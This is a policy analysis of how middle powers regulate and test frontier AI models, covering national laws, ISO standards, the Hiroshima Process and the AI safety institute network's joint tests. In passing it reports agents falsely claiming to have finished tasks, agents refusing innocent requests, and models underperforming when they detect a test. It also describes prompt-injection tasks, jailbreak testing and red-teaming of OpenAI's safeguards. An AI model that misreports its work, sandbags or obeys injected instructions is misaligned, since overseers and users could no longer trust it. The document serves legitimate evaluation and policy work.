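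Only 22 percent of provisions are in binding law, but this figure counts a sentence in a strategy document the same as a duty in a statute, so a country can lower it just by publishing more guidance. Other results are harder to attribute to the counting method. Schwab and colleagues found that eleven jurisdictions had at least one provision on each of the four subjects, but only five had more than one on each. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. Most of the public bodies involved got their powers before general-purpose AI became a concern, and deal mainly with the companies that use AI, not those that build it.

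The most important finding for frontier risk is that no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Article 32 requires developers to assess risks, but Schwab and colleagues probably don't count this because they treat risk assessment and evaluation as separate subjects. A rule counts as evaluation only if it tells somebody to measure or check something and specifies what. A Korean developer could satisfy a general duty to assess risks by writing down its opinion of them, whereas an evaluation duty would require it to run an experiment, such as giving the model to biologists and recording how much it helps them.

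Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, is weaker still. It has no compute threshold and doesn't require companies to assess or report on their models. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and then offer guidance. In practice, officials make requests, as they did to OpenAI over Sora 2, and a company that values its relations with Tokyo may agree.

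| | Models covered | Main duties on the developer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10²⁶ operations, plus two other conditions | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | 30 million won (about $20,300) |
| EU | 10²⁵ operations (presumed to carry systemic risk) | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from cyberattack | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
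| California | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents (the framework only if revenue exceeds $500 million) | $1 million per violation |
| Japan | No threshold | Cooperate with government policy | None |

With fines this small, South Korea differs from Japan in practice mainly because the Korean ministry has a legal right to a report. That right could still be useful, since a written assessment gives officials something to question and a later government could raise the fine without designing a new system.

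### Can one country's rule change a model everywhere?

A Korean rule will do little about catastrophic risk if developers can comply in South Korea alone. Christoph and Iradukunda, both of whom Schwab and colleagues cite, disagree about whether developers can do this. Christoph thinks they can, because producing a second, thinner set of documents for less demanding countries costs a developer very little.

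Developers can vary what a product does and where it is available by country, as well as their paperwork. In January 2026, after Grok users made sexualised images of real people, X said it would block such images where they were illegal. It could do this by checking users' locations, without changing Grok's weights. In 2024, Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models (which handle images as well as text) from the EU, citing uncertainty about European rules, but released them elsewhere.

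Iradukunda bases the opposing case on the commitments in the EU's Code of Practice. The code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to evaluate their most capable models for four kinds of danger: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They also agree to reduce those dangers and protect the models' weights from theft. If Iradukunda is right that these commitments apply to the model itself, the code sets a worldwide standard for the companies that sign it.

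These positions are closer than they look. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where regulators may eventually require changes to the model itself, provided they specify them early enough. Iradukunda's claim covers only companies that have signed.

Some safety measures that a developer adopts for one country probably spread to others. Once a developer has tested a model and learned that it can help make a nerve agent, it knows this about every copy. Protecting the weights only in Europe would be pointless, because a thief could take them from a data centre somewhere else. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights, and keeping a second version without that training would mean extra work for little benefit. But labels, incident reports and filters that sit outside the model can all be limited to one country, and most of the specific requirements in South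 Korea's Act are of this kind.

Even where a measure spreads, the EU may not have caused it. The code drew heavily on safety policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already adopted, so their testing might look much the same without it. Comparing the signatories with Meta, which refused to sign, gives only weak evidence, because the companies that signed may already have been more careful. It would be better evidence if a developer had refused to run a test before signing, then ran it afterward on a model sold worldwide.

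Leicht doubts that this route will achieve much. According to Schwab and colleagues, he thinks the EU's law has faltered through repeated delays and that punishing American frontier developers has become politically difficult. He recommends that middle powers concentrate on how people use AI in their own countries. The EU gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, according to 이 and 남 (2026: *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*). Using those powers to make a developer repeat an inadequate test before a worldwide release would be strong evidence against Leicht's view.

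South Korea has much less bargaining power than the EU, and its law currently requires less. Every model above its threshold is also above the EU's, and California uses the same threshold as South Korea. A developer that sells in all three places could probably translate its existing safety documents into Korean and file them. To get anything new, the ministry would have to use the Article 32 notice to name a particular test, such as an outside laboratory's check of whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. Such a test might be less of a burden to a developer than losing its Korean users, and the result would be useful in every country.

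Australia may try something like this first. OpenAI told the Australian government in September 2026 that an AI agent had broken into a government website, and the government judged that it had received too little information. In November the government announced plans for a law that would require independent evaluation of frontier models and reporting of incidents, with a new regulator to enforce it, according to ZDNet Korea. The duties would apply to any frontier company that wants to do business in Australia, but the government has not decided exactly which models they will cover or when they will start.

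## Standards and voluntary reporting: ISO, the Hiroshima Process and Singapore

If South Korea's ministry wanted to require a particular safety test, it would need a description of the test that developers in other countries could follow. Experts write such descriptions at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner for electrical technology, the IEC, where a middle power has the same vote as the United States. Japan started the Hiroshima Process, which asks developers to report on how they manage risk, and Singapore has brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. The documents these efforts produce are voluntary, so they can reduce catastrophic risk only if developers choose to change their behaviour or governments later write them into law.

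### How a standard comes to bind anyone

A new AI standard starts as a proposal to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee whose members are national standards bodies. The members vote on whether to begin, a working group writes the text under an editor, and the members vote again on later drafts. In October 2024 the committee considered a proposed standard for describing machine-learning models, with a Chinese editor. The United States and Britain objected and seven countries, including South Korea, abstained, but the committee still asked for a twelve-week ballot (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). So the United States can't stop a project by itself, although a ballot is only an early step towards a published standard.

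ISO standards are voluntary, but a law can give a standard legal force, as the EU's AI Act does for European standards. In July 2026 Europe's standards bodies published the first standard written for the Act, which covers how providers of high-risk AI organise their quality controls. According to CEPA, once the European Commission recognises the standard, regulators will presume that companies following it meet the matching requirements. But it applies to particular uses of AI, and the Act's duties on frontier models are separate. Customers can also put pressure on companies to follow a standard, for example if banks refuse to buy software from a company without a certificate.

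South Korea has done some of the most visible work on testing standards among the middle powers. Jeon Jong-hong, a researcher at the state-funded institute ETRI, proposed an overview of how to test AI systems and edited it with Stuart Reid, a software testing specialist. ISO and IEC published it as TS 42119-2 in November 2025, after more than five years of work begun before ChatGPT's release. TS 42119-2 adapts older software testing standards to AI and adds checks for poor training data, bias, inputs designed to fool the model, and loss of accuracy over time. Jeon is also editing a document on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. That document is due in December 2027, and developers will probably have replaced today's models several times by then.

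Singapore proposed another part of the same series, on testing generative AI through red teaming and benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). ISO lists it as a draft that covers only systems with text input and text output. Japan is contributing to guidelines on auditing how companies manage AI, and in April 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) backed a Japanese editor, Yonosuke Harada, for them.

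These documents could make safety claims easier to compare, since developers can currently call almost any adversarial test "red teaming". But a developer could probably follow all of them without checking whether its model helps someone grow a dangerous virus. They describe how to plan a test and record the results, but don't specify which abilities are too dangerous to release. ETRI expects the published Korean standard to support testing of "high-impact" systems under South Korea's AI Basic Act, a category that doesn't include AI for biological research or hacking. The standards would matter for frontier models only if the ministry cited one in its notice on the largest models and added the specific dangers to test for.

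### What an ISO certificate covers

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires companies to assign responsibility for AI risks, assess those risks, document decisions, monitor how their systems perform and respond when something goes wrong. Private auditors check compliance and issue certificates under rules that ISO and IEC published in 2025. CEPA lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and IBM as certificate holders.

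A certificate doesn't mean that anyone outside the company has tested a model. Google's certification covers its cloud platform, office software and the Gemini app. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard doesn't mandate specific AI controls. In principle, a company could find that its model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, document the finding, accept the risk under its own rules and keep its certificate. It is also a little unclear whether OpenAI is certified. OpenAI writes that it "maintains" a 42001 management system for its products and models, but it describes its information-security credentials as certifications. The front page of OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists certificates for four other ISO standards but not for 42001.

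Good management can still help. If an employee discovers that a model has a dangerous ability the week before its release, it's useful for one person to be responsible for deciding what to do and recording the decision. Certification may have made some companies more orderly about this. But they seek it mainly to reassure corporate customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun publishing frameworks for severe risks in 2023, the year the standard came out. It's hard to give a middle power much credit for either the certifications or the frameworks.

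### What developers tell the Hiroshima Process

Japan began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when it chaired the G7, a group of seven large democracies. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations developing advanced AI. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor use of the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD turned the actions into a questionnaire, which it launched in February 2025.

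OECD (2025) reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all took part in the first round. By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and apparently Google had reported a second time, while Amazon had reported only in 2025. The list does not include Meta, xAI, Mistral, any Chinese developer, or any organisation from Singapore or the Gulf.

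The list also includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory, which has reported twice. The OECD wanted more participants of this kind. The second version of its questionnaire, released in May 2026, is simpler for small firms and has separate questions for firms that build models and firms that only use them. More than 50 organisations, including Amazon and Mistral, promised to complete it, according to OECD (2026). Six months later, neither Amazon nor Mistral had done so.

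OpenAI's first report, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), is a good example of how a frontier developer answers the questionnaire. It deals with catastrophic risk mostly by summarising the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy on dangerous abilities. Under this policy, a model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. The report also mentions tests for chemical, biological and cyber dangers and for a model's ability to act by itself, but gives no new results from them.

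Most of the specific evidence in the report was already public. OpenAI mentions more than 100 outside testers who tried to break GPT-4o, and links to the document it published about that model. It does the same for tests of o1 by two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo. When asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, OpenAI answered only "yes", as the form allowed. When asked how it works with others to reduce systemic risks, it began with child protection and elections, and mentioned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers only briefly, under research on AI's effects. A reader would learn more about how close a model was to helping with a weapon from OpenAI's own publications about that model.

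The OECD publishes organisations' answers in full without reviewing or verifying them, and warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. Its finding that many organisations are developing increasingly sophisticated ways to manage risk therefore rests on self-reports. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, notes that companies found the exercise useful internally. Answering the questions may well get a company's legal, security and research staff to talk to one another, but that would be a small safeguard against a catastrophe.

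Voluntary reporting also tends to attract developers that are already fairly open. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credits Anthropic with industry-leading transparency and OpenAI with strong external testing. It also urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic retreated between its first and second Hiroshima reports, and the process did not require it to justify the change to Japan or anyone else.

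Japan probably deserves credit for getting several American developers to answer the same questions in public, since the G7 might have chosen another subject in 2023. The answers are available worldwide, and they could affect catastrophic risk if the questions were harder. For instance, the OECD could ask when each model was last tested for biological weapons risks, who ran the test and whether the result delayed the release. Developers might then stop reporting, but their refusal would be informative.

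### Singapore's research agenda and testing tools

Singapore has concentrated on what researchers should study and how companies should test. In May 2026 it hosted its second international meeting on AI safety, which led to an updated "Singapore Consensus" with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, contributed in a personal capacity. No one from xAI or DeepSeek was listed as a contributor.

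*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) deals with catastrophic risk more directly than the ISO standards do. It warns that a major biological attack using AI may be possible "within months or years". It calls for research on tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and on ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI. It also calls for clear limits on abilities that would let a model undermine human control. People from competing American and Chinese companies helped to write these priorities.

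Other hosts can also bring the two sides together, though perhaps not the same people. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly in Beijing, had contributors from Chinese companies and from European universities and non-profits, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This is modest evidence that Singapore can arrange conversations that Beijing can't.

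Casper and Mindermann describe the consensus as a scientific agreement, "not a policy document". It doesn't commit any company to the research. They also note that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. Better methods won't help much if companies have no strong reason to use them. There is no well-documented example so far of a developer or funder starting a project because of the consensus, which is the evidence needed to show that it had an effect.

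The same meeting produced a companion report with ten principles for AI agents, systems that can carry out many steps with little supervision. One, "least privilege", means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. Another is that people must be able to interrupt it. Applied strictly, these two principles could prevent serious accidents, since an agent with no access to a power company's network would have a harder time damaging it. But the report drew its practices partly from frontier developers, so they influenced Singapore at least as much as it influenced them. The report may still help smaller companies that use agents but have no safety team.

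Singapore's testing tools are for similar companies. The government offers the AI Verify toolkit, a starter kit for testing applications built on language models, and a sandbox for trying out methods of checking AI products. A hospital could use such tools to see whether its chatbot invents medical advice or reveals patients' records, but not to remove a dangerous ability from the underlying model. Singapore's draft ISO standard builds on this work and could help the tools spread to other countries, but it would keep their focus on finished products.

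No public record shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google ran a new dangerous-capability test, delayed a model or changed its weights because of an ISO standard, the Hiroshima Process or anything Singapore wrote. The publicly visible changes are certificates and completed questionnaires. Some such tests, delays or model changes could have happened privately, since researchers take ideas home from meetings.

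### Could middle powers certify what the great powers can't check?

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more optimistic about what such institutions could become. Tran notes that even the people who build a large model can't fully explain its outputs, and that commercial secrecy and national security make outside inspection harder still. Regulators therefore turn to procedures such as audits, certificates and required disclosures. If the United States and China can't verify each other's AI systems or promises, a technically capable country that deals with both could certify them, or help the two sides agree on rules. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states".

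Tran's main analogy is drug regulation. Regulators have approved medicines without fully understanding how they work, because clinical trials and later monitoring gave them enough evidence to judge. Similarly, a government might be able to judge a model's safety without understanding every calculation inside it.

Tran's strongest evidence of influence comes from South Korea. After the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep sending American equipment to their Chinese factories without a licence for each shipment. The two companies lead an industry that, by Tran's figures, makes more than 60 percent of the world's memory chips, which gave Washington a reason to agree. This is leverage by the definition used here, since Washington probably would not have granted the waivers otherwise. But the leverage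 came from chip manufacturing, and no one asked South Korea to certify anything. Tran also acknowledges that the waivers depended on the US president's goodwill and were in doubt by mid-2025. Another of Tran's examples, South Korea's trusted status under the AI diffusion rule, was worth little once Washington abandoned the rule.

For Singapore, Tran points to its undersea cables, its data centres and a governance framework that industry groups have used as a template since 2019. For India, the main example is the G20 summit in New Delhi in 2023, where the Indian government moved the discussion of AI towards economic development and inclusion. These cases show that a government can affect the language other governments use and how local companies run their systems. Washington did not accept Singapore's or India's word about a Chinese model in any of these cases, nor did Beijing accept it about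 an American one. In the conclusion, Tran does not claim to offer a full causal theory or to show a direct link between a country's central position and its leverage.

A more basic objection is that a certifier can certify little without access to the model. The comparison with medicines fails here because a drug regulator can demand trial data and block a product's sale, while Singapore has no such power over OpenAI or DeepSeek. Schwab and colleagues found the same weakness in almost every evaluation body they examined. The World Internet Conference's study of 24 countries similarly concluded that most had suitable institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verification.

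Suppose Washington wanted assurance that a new Chinese model couldn't help make a biological weapon. Singapore's testers would need to use the model with its safety filters switched off, because a thief or a careless developer could remove the filters. They would also need biologists who could judge whether the model's answers would work or only sounded plausible, and a way to confirm that the developer later released the same model they had tested. The model might still detect the test and perform below its ability, a problem that Casper and Mindermann treat as a research priority. The Chinese developer would also have to trust Singapore not to pass its secrets to Washington.

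Openly published weights remove some of these obstacles, because Singapore could test a Chinese model such as GLM 5.3 without anyone's permission. But American laboratories could do the same, so Washington would have less need for a broker. A middle power is most useful for verifying models and data centres that developers keep closed, but it has the least access to these.

Some promises are easier to check because the inspector doesn't need a copy of the weights. A neutral inspector could, for example, count the chips in a data centre or confirm that a developer has a working procedure for reporting incidents. Casper and Mindermann recommend research on hardware that would let companies or states prove they were keeping a commitment without revealing proprietary information. A country that helped build and test such hardware before the United States and China needed it might later have a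 real role in verification. Schwab and colleagues similarly argue that middle powers can't write a treaty that binds frontier developers, but can build the "operational machinery" around one. They also cite Chatham House's view that serious coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments have existing institutions to build on.

The United States and China would also both have to accept Singapore as the broker. Singapore has earned some trust from researchers in both countries, but in November 2026 the US government put it on a list of places from which buyers might divert chips to China. If the US government doubts Singapore's control over server shipments, it is unlikely to rely on a Singaporean certificate for a Chinese model.

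## The international network of AI safety institutes

Singapore's AI safety institute belongs to a network of ten members that compare testing methods and have sometimes tested the same model together. The network can't require any developer to provide a model. It can lower catastrophic risk only if developers give its members models worth testing, or if someone acts on what the members find.

### How the network dropped "safety" from its name

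At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to cooperate on AI safety science, and their institutes first met in San Francisco that November, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Neither China nor any Gulf state is a member. The United States was the first chair, and testing foundation models was one of three opening priorities, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

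The two leading members soon dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* presents as a sign of the institute's focus on national security. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network also dropped the word at a December meeting in San Diego, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

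The official reason for the name change, given in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, is that the network's priorities had evolved and the science of evaluation had to keep pace with the technology. The American account gives a better idea of the politics. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, says that CAISI takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". No government has said publicly that Washington wanted "safety" removed, but the new name suits American policy, and the other members had good reason to keep the United States in. The change probably made little difference to the work, which had been about testing methods from the start.

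### Staff, money and powers

The Asian institutes are small. Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) puts its staff at about 30, including part-timers, compared with about 60 at CAISI and 200 at the UK institute. In December 2025 the Japanese government decided to double Japan AISI's staff. Hiring may be difficult, because AI specialists are scarce and civil service rules restrict what the institute can offer them. Japan AISI, which calls itself a "virtual organization", also works with 12 ministries and agencies and five research bodies, and it admits that its partners' differing rules on handling information slow its responses.

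Its job is to do research for the government, work out evaluation methods and help develop standards. Much of what it has published is guidance for ordinary companies, such as a handbook for chief AI officers. It lists building its own capacity to evaluate models as a future direction.

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 as part of the research body ETRI. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to assess risks and help Korean companies overcome obstacles abroad, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. A ZDNet Korea headline in September 2026 reported that six people were evaluating safety. The institute tested 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026. If six people did all of that work, they averaged a little over two person-months per model. That might be enough to run standard tests, but not to find out how much a model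 would help a trained biologist.

Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. Japan AISI (2025) describes the centre as a provider of testing tools. The network has run most of its multilingual tests with one of these tools, Moonshot.

Budgets are harder to compare. Singapore set up the Digital Trust Centre with S$50 million in 2022, two years before the centre became a safety institute, but that money was for research on trustworthy technology in general. The British government gave the forerunner of the UK institute £100 million in 2023, all for work on advanced AI.

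None of the three Asian institutes can make a developer hand over a model or stop a release. South Korea's science ministry has some powers under the AI Basic Act, but the institute can only give it technical advice.

### Three joint tests

| Published | Models | Languages | Size | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one test of three | Three public benchmarks | United States, UK and Singapore |
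| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | Over 6,000 translated prompts, 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 hacking tasks | Nine members, with some American analysis |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed agents, and two unnamed models for cybersecurity | 9 | About 1,500 agent tasks and two cybersecurity benchmarks | Nine members, without the United States |

In the first test, three teams gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school maths problems and got different scores. Singapore's team scored it at 89.9 percent and the American team at 96.4 percent, although both used the same worked examples in their prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the differences to two settings, the limit on the length of the model's responses and the program's method for extracting its final answers. After Singapore fixed these settings, its score rose to 96.2 percent.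 If the team used the full standard set of 1,319 problems, the fixes added more than 80 correct answers.

The teams also got different scores on a reading test in which some questions had no answer. The American score was 82.7 and the British score 73.3, mainly because the Americans had told the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining their instructions. Neither team had made a mistake, but the American score measured what the model could do with careful prompting rather than the basic prompting the British used.

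A nine-point gap hardly matters for a reading test, but it would matter a great deal if governments required extra safeguards for any model that scored above a certain level on questions about dangerous viruses. The same model could then need the safeguards in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. The possibility of such inconsistent results is the best argument for the network's work. The network found the problem using a model that anyone could download.

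In the second test, members checked whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. They translated up to 699 prompts into each of nine languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Reviewers in each country judged the answers of two models and, on average, found 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. The safeguards usually worked slightly less well in other languages than in English. Both models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably.

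A third model marked the same answers, and it disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5 percent of the time in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 percent of the time in Japanese. They disagreed most often when the model being tested gave a warning and then helped anyway, and the marking model accepted the answer because of the warning. In one example, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The answer mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need. The marking model accepted this, but the human reviewer didn't.

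These results are only indicative because the main figures come from a single run in each language. Vij and colleagues also list both models as having 20 to 30 billion weights. That fits Gemma 2, but Mistral Large has 123 billion.

A separate part of the exercise tested Mistral Large's hacking ability. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits the United States with input and analysis for this part, but the later full report on languages doesn't list the US as a participant.

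The United States is also missing from the list for the third test, of AI agents. The testers gave each agent simulated tools, such as an email account, and three kinds of task. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In the last kind, the user's request was innocent but vague, and the agent could leak information by accident, for example by emailing someone with the same name as the intended recipient.

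According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the agents passed about 40 percent of the tasks in English. The better agent's best result in any language was about 57 percent, and the weaker agent's was about 35 percent. The models that marked the tests disagreed with people 23 to 28 percent of the time and were usually too lenient.

The test was narrower than its 1,500 tasks make it sound. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks, and versions of those 158 tasks in nine languages make up nearly all of the total. An agent failed if it helped a fraudster, but it could also fail by refusing an innocent request or being unable to use its tools. So a pass rate of 40 percent doesn't mean that the agents did harm in all of the other 60 percent of cases.

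Testers from the UK, Australia and the EU ran the cybersecurity part of the testing. They found that raising the limit on an agent's output from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens of text per task led to almost no extra successes. They also found software bugs in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the agents failed, so the agents may have been somewhat more capable than their scores suggested.

The network doesn't appear to have published a fourth joint test of this kind. South Korea and Singapore continued on their own, publishing a test of data leaks by AI agents in June 2026. ZDNet Korea reports that agents that did their tasks well were often no better at protecting data, and that some claimed to have finished a job without running the tools it required. The published report identifies the models only as A, B and C, so customers can't tell which ones to avoid and the developers face no public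 pressure to fix the leaks.

Few of the models in these tests were frontier models. Llama 3.1 405B came closest. It was one of the strongest open-weight models of 2024, but Meta had released it four months before the results came out. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were also already public, and were weaker than the leading American models of the time. One of the unnamed agents was a large closed model and may have been a frontier model. There is no public sign that any developer changed a model because of the joint tests. Vij and colleagues offer developers some lessons, but acknowledge that developers may already know about some of the problems.

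### The 2026 guide for evaluators

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and published its first guidance document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The document is for "third-party evaluators", meaning people outside the developer who test models for a government or business. It takes them through an evaluation in order:

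- decide what the test is for, and choose a benchmark that measures it
- adjust the prompts and settings until the model performs as well as the purpose requires
- report results only from questions that played no part in those adjustments (as a starting point, 20 to 30 percent of the total)
- state whether the model's safeguards were on or off
- compare a sample of any automatic marking with human judgement
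- keep full records, report the uncertainty, and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or realised it was in a test

Much of this comes from the joint tests. The advice on adjusting prompts matters most for catastrophic risk, because a tester who puts too little effort into the prompts can make a dangerous model look harmless. An institute that copied the British approach to the reading test in 2024 would have underestimated Llama's score by nine points.

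The document leaves out most of what a government would want to know about a model that might help someone make a weapon. It doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, assessments by specialists, or studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful. It also omits how likely a model is to misbehave and how to interpret the results. The network explains that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests, and it plans to cover agents next. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, reports that members had still not settled whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the model could cause harm.

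The guide also depends heavily on American work. It repeatedly refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, a draft by CAISI, and NIST said in its February announcement that the network's early consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. The basic method came largely from the United States and the United Kingdom, while the smaller members supplied languages, translators and some of the test tasks.

### What developers show the UK

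The UK institute has tested frontier models since November 2023, often before their release. In 2024 the UK and American institutes separately tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its public release, covering biological and cyber abilities among others, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). More recently, OpenAI gave the UK institute a new model to test on a simulated company network. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-stage attack in two of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

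In September 2025, OpenAI described how the UK institute's findings had led to fixes. Since May of that year, the institute's testers had been trying to get past the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave them access to unreleased prototypes of safeguards, the internal reasoning of its monitoring system, and versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product and how it enforced its rules, and retrained some of the filters that detect dangerous requests.

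Britain is a middle power by the definition used here, and no Asian government has publicly obtained a result this good. The fixes dealt with a catastrophic danger, and OpenAI had no reason to limit them to British users. It is less certain that Britain had leverage. OpenAI had invited the testers and wanted to know about the weaknesses, so it might have found some through private contractors anyway. The fixes also didn't require it to give up a product or, as far as outsiders know, delay one.

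### What developers have agreed with Japan and South Korea

Japan's institute has signed memorandums with two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), the institute and Anthropic agreed to exchange information and good practice on how companies can evaluate their models. Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026) describes an agreement with OpenAI to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on evaluation and cybersecurity. Neither published summary mentions access to released or unreleased models.

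South Korea signed three agreements with AI companies between April and June 2026. The science ministry's April agreement with Google DeepMind covers safety frameworks and testing methods. In June, the Korean institute agreed with OpenAI to share knowledge about testing in high-risk fields and to develop evaluations suited to the Korean language. DigitalToday notes that OpenAI had already signed similar memorandums with the American, British and Japanese institutes, and that OpenAI and the Korean institute still had to work out the specific tasks. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC* reports that South Korea had asked for this relationship. The ministry's agreement with Anthropic, also in June, goes somewhat further because it includes joint safety evaluations of models and autonomous agents by the company and the Korean institute.

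None of this had led to a pre-release test by August 2026, when Money Today reported that the institute had done all 42 of its evaluations after the models were public. The country has no legal or institutional channel for receiving a model early, and the ministry didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether it would create one. The ministry said South Korea leads other countries in publishing results for commercial models. But for most of the 42 models, the institute had published only the name and the subjects tested. It had published full results only for Kanana, from the Korean company Kakao.

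Australia's agreement with Anthropic shows what a middle power can ask for. Anthropic promised to share its findings on emerging AI capabilities and risks and to take part in joint evaluations, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026). The article says the agreement mirrors the company's arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. If so, the Japanese agreement may cover more than its summary mentions.

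Singapore's public work with developers has mostly involved models already on the market. In late 2024 its government had people from nine Asian countries look for cultural bias in models from Anthropic, Meta and others. Such testing is useful for Asian users but has little to do with catastrophic risk.

### Why developers cooperate, and what happens if they refuse

Expertise explains much of the difference between Britain and the others. A developer that shares an unreleased model with the UK institute gets work it would struggle to do itself, from people who have tested many of its competitors' models and can consult the security services about weapons. Kim has said the UK leads the world in this and his own institute has spent two years trying to catch up (김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*). An institute with six evaluators can offer OpenAI knowledge of Korean, but otherwise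 much less than the UK institute can.

Developers also have to trust an institute with their secrets. An unreleased model is commercially valuable, and a description of how to get past its safeguards could be dangerous if it leaked. Japan's arrangement is a poor fit for this because its many partners have different rules on information. South Korea's problem is that Kim wants to publish as much as possible from now on. He has said that companies can refuse publication or ask for anonymity, which should reassure them but will also make the results less useful to everyone else.

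The law has played a small part so far. The UK doesn't require developers to submit their models. In November 2024, Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether Britain's apparent move away from such a requirement would hamper cooperation. The US government has more leverage because the companies are under its jurisdiction. Five of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) take part in CAISI's pre-release tests. In August 2026 the White House discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with the riskiest closed models, according to Money Today.

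A company looking for customers in a new country also has a commercial reason to be friendly to its government. Anthropic signed its memorandum with Japan the same week it announced its Tokyo office, and its agreement with South Korea came with the opening of an office in Seoul. But a memorandum about sharing good practice is an easy way to build goodwill, and a government that is pleased with it may not ask for more.

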